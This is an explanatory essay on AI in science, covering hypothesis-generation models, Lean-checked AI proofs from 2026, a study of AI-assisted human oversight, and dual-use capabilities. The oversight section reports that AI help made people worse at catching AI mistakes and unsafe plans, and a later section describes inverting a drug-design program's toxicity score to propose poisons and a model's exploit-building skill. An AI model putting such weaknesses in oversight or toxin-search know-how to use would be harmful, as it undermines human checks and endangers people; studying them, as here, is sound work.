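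However, these measures record what scientists did next rather than what turned out to be true. Hydroxychloroquine would count as a success by these measures because it entered many COVID-19 trials, although large trials found that it didn't help hospitalized patients. The 19 correct predictions that the text-only model missed include oxygen, zinc, vitamin D and alcohol, which appear in so many medical papers that a simple list of common substances might also have included them.

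Only part of the improvement comes from knowing about the scientists. A version of the model that ignored authors also clearly beat the text-only model, perhaps because it left out vague words. Sourati and Evans better isolated the effect of including authors in a separate test with a different kind of neural network. Including them raised precision from 48% to 62% for thermoelectric materials, from 50% to 58% for ferroelectric ones and from 58% to 74% for solar-cell materials. These gains are substantial but much smaller than 100%.

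The network can also predict who will make a discovery. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest for thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% published a discovery within a year. Sourati and Evans warn that someone could use such a system as a "scoop-machine" to reach other scientists' results before they do. Used this way, it would speed up science but, in the economists' terms, substitute for those scientists.

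### Avoiding the crowd

Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that when researchers share data, methods and collaborators, they trust each other's results more, even though their agreement is weaker evidence because they didn't reach it independently. These researchers may also leave good ideas outside their field unexplored.

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold. Some papers had linked the syndrome to thick blood, and others had reported that fish oil made blood thinner, but no paper had connected the two findings. Later experiments supported his hypothesis.

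Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, want to find such ideas automatically. They reject both Turing's goal of imitating people and Engelbart's goal of extending what people already do, and propose AI that thinks of what people would not. Their program gives each material two scores. The first, a, is its distance from the property in the network of papers and authors. The second, p, is its scientific plausibility, which they estimate from how similarly papers use the two names. They put both on the same scale, with zero as the average, and combine them:

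score = β·a + (1 − |β|)·p

The number β runs from −1 to 1. At 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour materials that the property's experts are likely to think of, and positive values favour materials they are likely to miss. At either extreme, plausibility doesn't count at all. Three invented drugs for the same disease show the effect, with the winner at each setting in bold:

| Drug | p | a | β = −0.3 | β = 0 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 |
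|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the disease's researchers | 2.0 | −1.0 | **1.70** | **2.00** | 1.10 | −0.40 |
| Plausible, but from a distant field | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.50 | **1.35** | 1.10 |
| Distant and implausible | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.30 | −1.00 | −0.10 | **1.40** |

Raising β from moderate to high shifts the results from plausible drugs that researchers would have overlooked to drugs that they had good reason to ignore.

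### Judging hypotheses that nobody has tested

Sourati and Evans called the hypotheses with high β "alien". As they expected, scientists later published fewer of these, and usually took longer to publish the ones they did. But a hypothesis can go unpublished because it is original or because it is bad, so Sourati and Evans also needed a way to judge the ones that nobody had tested.

Sourati and Evans used theoretical scores, which were available for 178 of the 404 properties they studied. For thermoelectric materials, which turn a difference in temperature into a voltage, the score was the power factor, calculated from quantum mechanics. For ferroelectric materials, it was a calculated polarisation. For drugs, it was how close a drug's targets were to the proteins involved in the disease on a map of interacting proteins. As β rose above zero, the share of hypotheses that scientists later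 published dropped quickly, but the average theoretical score did not fall much until β reached about 0.4. Sourati and Evans conclude that hypotheses with β between 0.2 and 0.3 are "very likely to yield successful scientific results".

Results varied widely by disease. This table gives the average theoretical score for several diseases, followed by the share of hypotheses that matched later discoveries.

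| | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alopecia (hair loss) | 0.15 (37%) | 0.17 (26%) | 0.20 (25%) |
| Glaucoma | 0.36 (14%) | 0.38 (10%) | 0.33 (8%) |
| Asthma | 0.35 (10%) | 0.33 (9%) | 0.24 (16%) |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 0.34 (33%) | 0.30 (25%) | 0.14 (13%) |
| Carcinoma | 0.16 (15%) | 0.09 (12%) | −0.18 (10%) |

Alopecia is one of their best examples, because the score rises as the hypotheses become more alien. But scientists later reported a quarter of even the most alien hypotheses in the table, so people were not that unlikely to think of them. For many other diseases, the score fell as soon as β rose above zero.

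The scores measure only part of what matters. A good thermoelectric material needs a high power factor, but it also has to conduct heat badly. If two materials have the same power factor and one conducts heat ten times as well, that one is only a tenth as good by the usual measure. The ferroelectric scores came from a list of 167 compounds, and Sourati and Evans gave every other compound a zero, whether or not anyone had calculated its polarisation. A drug that blocks a protein is as close to that protein on the map as a drug that stimulates it, though one might treat the disease and the other might worsen it.

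Sourati and Evans call the scores conservative because they rest on accepted theory and could underrate a surprising material. The scores could also overrate one, particularly where nobody has checked the theory against experiments on similar materials. Someone may also have already tried an "alien" idea, failed and published nothing. Sourati and Evans suggest that future versions could account for such failures.

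The simulations therefore show that many of these hypotheses are reasonable enough to test, but not that they are likely to be true. Sourati and Evans did no laboratory tests. A laboratory could check this by testing 50 hypotheses chosen with β at 0.25, 50 chosen with β at 0 and 50 chosen by experts, without telling the people who run the experiments which are which.

### Unfamiliar and incomprehensible ideas

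Every hypothesis in this work has the form "this material has this property", which people can understand, although the word "alien" suggests otherwise. Minoxidil, a common treatment for hair loss, began as a drug for high blood pressure. A skin specialist might never have thought of trying it for hair loss, but would have easily understood the suggestion. Ideas like this are unfamiliar only because experts on the drug and experts on the disease seldom meet.

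Sourati and Evans suggest that another kind of AI could make up for limits that all people share, such as difficulty thinking about combinations of many drugs. With 4,000 drugs, there are about 8 million possible pairs and 8.5 million billion possible sets of five. Nobody could search through all those sets unaided, and the reason one set worked might involve too many interactions for anyone to follow. Doctors could still test that set on patients. They used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

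People can use a hypothesis without understanding the reasons for it, provided they understand what it predicts. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Krenn and colleagues make a similar distinction between prediction and understanding, and that they see AI as a possible "microscope", a source of inspiration or, eventually, something that itself understands.

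People would be in a weaker position if they couldn't understand even the claim. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that AI might reach parts of mathematics that people cannot, because it can work with symbols without attaching meaning to them. In mathematics a computer may check the result, but in chemistry or biology someone has to turn the idea into an experiment. If AI alone could do that, people would have to trust it on both the idea and the test. *Creativity in AI* (2024) warns that discoveries people can't understand could go far beyond human knowledge and lead to machines people can't control.

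Even understandable hypotheses come with less explanation the more alien they are. The walk from coronaviruses to progesterone passed through papers that a doctor could read and judge. When a drug and a disease are far apart in the network, the chain of papers between them is long or missing, and the main evidence for the hypothesis is that papers use the two names in similar ways.

### Whether AI widens or narrows science

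Most scientists don't use AI designed to steer them away from topics that others are already studying. The largest study of their work, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that AI has narrowed the range of topics they study. It examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. A language model placed the papers in an abstract space, with similar topics close together. Random batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Scientists who followed up on AI papers also engaged with each other's work 22% less.

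Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens because AI works best where data is plentiful, so its users concentrate on those areas. If so, the narrowing comes partly from which problems scientists choose, and AI that needed less data might have a different effect. Most of the papers used older kinds of AI, and the evidence on language models is preliminary.

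The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers could cluster around a topic that nobody had studied before and still make science broader. The comparison would be more worrying if AI drew scientists away from subjects that nobody else was studying.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and to receive more citations, though this depended on how the researchers used it. Novelty was especially high when they adapted AI to their field rather than just importing it as a tool. Papers can be new compared with earlier work and still be much alike, as might happen if a hundred laboratories each used the same new method on proteins.

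Language models could narrow science more directly by giving everyone the same ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for research ideas when exploring a new direction, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) tested the ideas that such models produce. The study asked the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate ideas that models had generated from their papers, and 6,749 did. Models that answer without first reasoning produced ideas similar to one another, while reasoning models covered a wider range. But no model proposed, without being asked, that something might have no effect, which people do more readily. Evans also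 found that after ChatGPT's release, published claims of no effect became much rarer and the range of ideas shrank. The timing fits an effect of AI, but other changes in science could have contributed.

The scientists contributed to the narrowing too. They rated ideas higher when they resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. Evans trained a model on these ratings, and it predicted scientists' opinions better than leading models did. The model is an example of behaviourally aligned AI, and it could help someone guess which proposals reviewers will like. But a laboratory that used it to choose what to test would probably reject the hypotheses that Sourati and Evans set out to find.

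### What happens in the laboratory

Some AI-generated hypotheses have held up in experiments. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a robot called Adam, which studied yeast genes, was the first machine to make a scientific discovery by running its own experiments. It kept a list of competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, used a similar cycle to search for drugs.

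A more recent case resembles both uses of Sourati and Evans's method. José Penadés had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria passes genes between species. Before publishing the answer, he gave the problem to a Google AI system. According to Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents*, two days later the system's top hypothesis matched his conclusion. It also offered four others, including one that his laboratory had never considered and is now investigating. The top hypothesis is impressive evidence that AI can reach an expert's conclusion quickly, but the new one would add more to what the laboratory knows if it turns out to be right.

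Google DeepMind (2026) has since published its research on Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents propose, debate and improve hypotheses, and is making the system available to individual researchers. Single successes like Penadés's don't show how often such hypotheses fail, since people are more likely to talk about the ones that worked. Aidan Toner-Rodgers's study, which seemed to offer broader evidence, turned out to be unusable. MIT has "no confidence" in its data, according to a note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

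Testing ideas is slower than producing them. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and outside researchers had made 736 of them by the time the company published the work in 2023. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Some also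 reported a shift towards safer questions. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users, and it measures what scientists believe rather than what their laboratories produced.

Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

A longer list of ideas doesn't help a laboratory that already has more than it can test. Suppose it can test ten hypotheses a month and one in twenty is right. It will make a discovery every two months on average, whether it chooses from 20 ideas or 2,000. AI speeds up discovery there only by helping the laboratory choose better hypotheses, for example by raising the success rate to one in ten.

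The value of testing a hypothesis depends on how long the discovery would otherwise have taken, as well as on the chance of success. If a treatment would help 10,000 people a year, finding it one year before other scientists would have helps 10,000 more people, and finding it 20 years before helps 200,000 more. A laboratory could therefore do more good by testing alien hypotheses even if they succeeded only a tenth as often. But it would need to know that they succeed at least that often, which it can't learn from the simulations.

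Scientists may also be reluctant to test alien hypotheses. Each one combines two fields, and by design few people know both well enough to judge it. Ratings that Evans collected also suggest that scientists prefer ideas closer to their own. The network of authors could help identify people from each field who could work together, as Sourati and Evans propose.

Robots could do more of the testing, but James Zou, who builds virtual AI laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers. Codreanu told Hall that fields differ greatly in how easily people can check AI's output. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it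 does what AI predicts.

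## Mathematics: results beyond people that a computer can check

Mathematicians can test an AI's results without waiting for a laboratory. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That makes the systems superhuman at this task, but people could still check whether the proofs were correct.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, the proof assistant behind most of these results, is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write three things:

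1. A definition: a number is even if it equals 2 × a for some whole number a.
2. A statement: if m and n are even, so is m + n.
3. A proof: m is 2 × a and n is 2 × b, so m + n is 2 × (a + b), which is even.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, using only the definition and the rules of arithmetic. If the last step were 2 × (a × b), Lean would reject it. But Lean can't check that the definition matches what the author meant by "even", so a person has to read it. If the definition used 4 × a by mistake, a proof with 4 in place of 2 would pass, because it would be a correct proof about multiples of four.

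Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, has an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, the statement is:

`∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k`

This means that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3, then x^k + y^k never equals z^k. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

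A mathematician who knows Lean can spot such a mistake in a one-line statement, but many statements are far longer. Stating one version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. The code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October had code that did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code did.

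Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile its 13 million lines and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. Lean can also have faults. In 2026, its developers fixed one that could have let a false proof pass.

### The results of 2026

In May an OpenAI chatbot settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in the field's top journal if people alone had produced it.

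In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", Quanta Magazine reported. The proof was for a fluid with an outside force acting on it. Mathematicians expected this to be much easier than the case without a force, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and some disputed the credit and whether the Lean statement matched the informal one. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million Millennium Prize for the problem, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

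On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and they estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases.

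On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many considered the most important open problem in mathematics. He published four pages on his website and 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Mentions are a rough guide to importance, but the previous record was four problems in a year, so a different ranking would still show a sharp rise.

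### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954, describes particles that carry forces, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used its quantum version successfully for decades, but nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires proving that it is, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the first part. The mass gap was still open in late November.

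OpenAI announced this alongside two major results in mathematics and computer science, and gave each of the three results to a team of outside experts. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists the teams' tasks: understand the proof, verify it, explain it to people, check what it draws from earlier work and decide how to release it. The physicist David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the prize problem, with Edward Witten.

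Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on what the theorem stated. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem that establishes only that a quantum theory with the right symmetries exists, for example, might be satisfied by one whose particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

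The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction depends. Lean can't detect this, because a formal proof has to contain every step but doesn't have to record who thought of each one first.

Some scientists objected that the committee had withheld the proof while reviewing it. Douglas and colleagues answered that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile because readers then get the proof with an explanation of what it establishes. But they conceded that a committee shouldn't set the policy it applies. On 25 November they released all of OpenAI's remaining material and marked it unassessed.

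AI played a much smaller part in *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation*, which deals with a related theory in two dimensions. According to its disclosure statement (2026), people had the main ideas by February and later used OpenAI's models to prove seven technical lemmas and propositions, which they reviewed one at a time. Readers can ask the paper's authors why the argument works.

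### How Axiom divided the work

Agents can also check what people have already proved. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. According to 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), an earlier team of 15 people took six years to formalise one part of the proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

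Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the staff chose the goal and gave the agents an initial blueprint that drew on 139 books and papers. They list 31 contributors, with 26 in engineering roles and eight in mathematical ones, including four people in both. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the project had 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

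Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst was a step that fails for one particular group in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that the repair was a collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on. The repair used a theory Solomon developed in 1976 and produced a new theorem. So the agents could follow the literature line by line more thoroughly than any person had, but people who had spent their careers on the subject still helped with the repair.

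People had not finished checking the statement, though. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional, or "sporadic", groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than intended.

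### What is left for mathematicians

Go players could keep competing with each other after AlphaGo, but djbinder points out that mathematicians are in a different position because a theorem needs to be proved only once. Reactions to the October release ranged from delight to condemnation. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and expected mathematical research to change massively. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) compared the complaint to the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, who had asked him to prove his identities. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Ben Green, who helped convene a meeting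 at the Royal Society in response, saw the potential for a golden age but also a threat to much of what mathematicians value.

Loh (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that there won't be enough people for all the jobs that need doing. One of those jobs may be choosing questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Some are ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine describes how he worked out the most sensible version of each. The Yang–Mills committee did something similar when it asked what the theorem ought to say. We can tell little from the 2026 results about whether AI could do this too, because OpenAI gave its model problems that people had already found worth asking.

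Understanding and explaining are the other candidates. Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, could not have been farther apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The proofs evidently contain ideas that a specialist can recognise and learn from, but a specialist has to look for them. The first write-up of another of Alpöge's results was hard to follow. Phillip Engel streamlined the argument in a note and did the calculations himself until he was convinced, according to Quanta Magazine.

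A proof that nobody understands is still useful to people who only need to know that a result is true. Many papers prove that something is true if the Riemann hypothesis is, and a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis would immediately remove that condition. But mathematicians also value a proof for its methods, which they can apply elsewhere, and for showing why a result is true. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer work through more than a thousand cases, mathematicians complained that the proof lacked these benefits.

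A proof can also be readable but wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error. They were ordinary papers, written for people to read, with no Lean code. The 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis are correct, but there are too many for anyone to read in a lifetime of spare evenings.

Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them, some practical. He allows that people could instead leave the understanding to AI too. That might produce more theorems faster, but it would end mathematics as most mathematicians practise it, since they took up the subject to understand it. A checked proof that nobody understands is therefore better seen as unfinished than as useless. It settles the question, and people can explain it later, provided that universities and journals reward them for doing so.

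### Helping people judge AI's work

People have to judge legal opinions, summaries of medical research and an AI agent's plans for running a factory, because no computer can certify such work. They may not be able to if the AI knows more than they do or produces more than they can read. Researchers have proposed using AI to help them, an idea they call amplified or scalable oversight. An AI critic can point out possible mistakes, two AIs can argue opposite sides in front of a person, or an AI can divide a large question into smaller ones.

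All of these work only if a person can check a specific point without being able to do the whole job. Someone with an hour can't read a 300-page contract, but if a critic flags clause 212 as contradicting the summary, they can read that clause. This fails if the critic picks the wrong clause, or if the person accepts the claim without checking it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions from eight collections. The questions included whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether an AI was being deceptive and whether a factual claim was true. They chose questions with reliable answers on which current models still made mistakes, and recruited 416 people online to answer them. Three people answered each question without help, three with the first kind of help and three with the second. Each group's verdict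 was its most common answer.

- For the first kind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave its three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The judges saw them in random order, so that they would not just pick the top one.
- For the second, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and shared them with the judge, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. This time the model also explained how each part served the overall question.

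Without help, the groups answered 62.5% of questions correctly and Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. Their mistakes differed enough that choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. Pairing Sonnet with a second AI, Gemini, added less. On the test questions, always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for pairing either model with people.

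The help hardly changed how often people were right overall, but it changed which questions they got right. For every 1,000 questions, the results with Sonnet work out like this:

| | Without help | Shown Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right where Sonnet alone was right | 498 | 546 |
| People right where Sonnet alone was wrong | 127 | 71 |
| People right in total | 625 | 617 |

An overseer matters most in the middle row, where the number of mistakes that people could have corrected fell by more than 40%. Gemini's help raised total accuracy slightly, to 64.5%, but lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong. The judges also became worse at recognising some dangerous plans. They were right about 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

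Seeing alternatives did little to make people question the AI. In one collection on deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method left people little to do. In a collection of questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's help lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The three conditions were not a proper randomised comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these changes. Each kind of help also used a different model, so the study can't show whether the method or the model made the difference.

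Shi and colleagues also tried leaving people's answers unchanged and having a computer choose between those and the AI's, mainly by how confident each side was. They tested 260 combinations of questions, models and ways of measuring confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination afterwards, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI, because confidence was too weak a sign of which answer was right. A correct answer from Sonnet had a 73% chance of being given with more confidence than a wrong one. For the groups of people, the figure was 64%, compared with 50% by chance.

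The results suggest that help should make mistakes easier to see without telling the person judging what to conclude. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but no verdict. Another option is to have the person judge first, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial, where radiologists read each scan before seeing the program's marks.

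The judges in this experiment were about as accurate as the AI, so the experiment can't show how well people would oversee a system far better than they are. Shi and colleagues think that overseeing such a system may require the AI to supply evidence, tests or smaller claims that people can check. The Yang–Mills committee had this kind of help, because Lean had checked the proof and left five experts to argue about what the theorem stated.

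## Software flaws and toxic molecules: abilities that serve attack and defence

An AI that recognises poisons or finds weaknesses in software is dual-use, whereas a computer-checked proof about finite groups does little harm, whoever uses it.

### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosted a conference on the security risks of new technology in chemistry and biology. The invitation led participants Fabio Urbina, of a drug company in North Carolina, and colleagues to try an experiment, as Hendrix reported in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (2022). They took a drug-design program that normally gave lower scores to molecules likely to be toxic, and changed it to give them higher scores. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of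 candidate poisons, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review. Some were known chemical weapons, and the program predicted that some of the new ones would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them and withheld the working details when they published in 2022.

A drug has to act on the disease without poisoning the patient, so a program that designs drugs needs good estimates of how toxic each candidate is. These estimates rank molecules from safest to most poisonous, so people can use them to find weapons as well as medicines. Any improvement that protects patients better is likely to make the estimates more accurate for the most poisonous molecules too.

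A predicted poison is far from being a weapon. The prediction may be wrong, and someone would still have to make the substance, which takes skill and equipment that a computer doesn't supply, and survive handling it. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a reply to the paper, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough of them. A group that can't make a known poison gains little from a list of new ones. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) described the paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies that use AI. The two views are compatible because the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but not how much closer that would bring them to a weapon.

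Lack of practical skill has been an obstacle with language models too. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. So few succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. In May 2025, Anthropic had already put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Both concern models that are now well over a year old, so neither settles how much the models of late 2026 could help.

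Software has no equivalent of the laboratory. An AI that can design an attack on a computer can often carry it out as well.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Defenders mainly need to find flaws in software, while attackers also need the separate skill of building exploits, which are code that takes advantage of those flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at both skills to release to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

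Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers have fixed both. Anthropic said that models like this could surpass "all but the most skilled humans", so it was not claiming superhuman skill. But the model could get through more code than any person could.

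The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

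However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier models is clearer for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But these organisations had also begun to spend much more on looking for flaws, and older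 models might have found many of the same ones for the same money.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools, though curl may have had few flaws left to find.

### Thousands of flaws and few patches

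Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first update, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity ("serious" from here on) by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. People, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws and 62% as serious.

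Fixing them went far more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Part of the reason was timing, since by convention maintainers get about 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Anthropic also thought it had failed to count some patches. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that covers only flaws already patched, as seems likely, the true average will be longer.

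Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

An AI that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them makes fixing more valuable, so it complements the people who fix them, in the economists' sense. But volunteer maintainers get more work without more pay.

The totals have kept growing. In October Anthropic said that Project Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had added another 5,500 by October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 of these had been rated serious so far. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. The totals don't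 measure how many flaws have been fixed, and outsiders cannot check the number verified or fixed in software that the partners own.

### What the critics say

In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play". He thought the danger was real but not unique to Mythos, because the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper, public models. Epoch AI describes Aisle's result more narrowly, saying that small models recognised several of the flaws, which may be easier than finding them from scratch.

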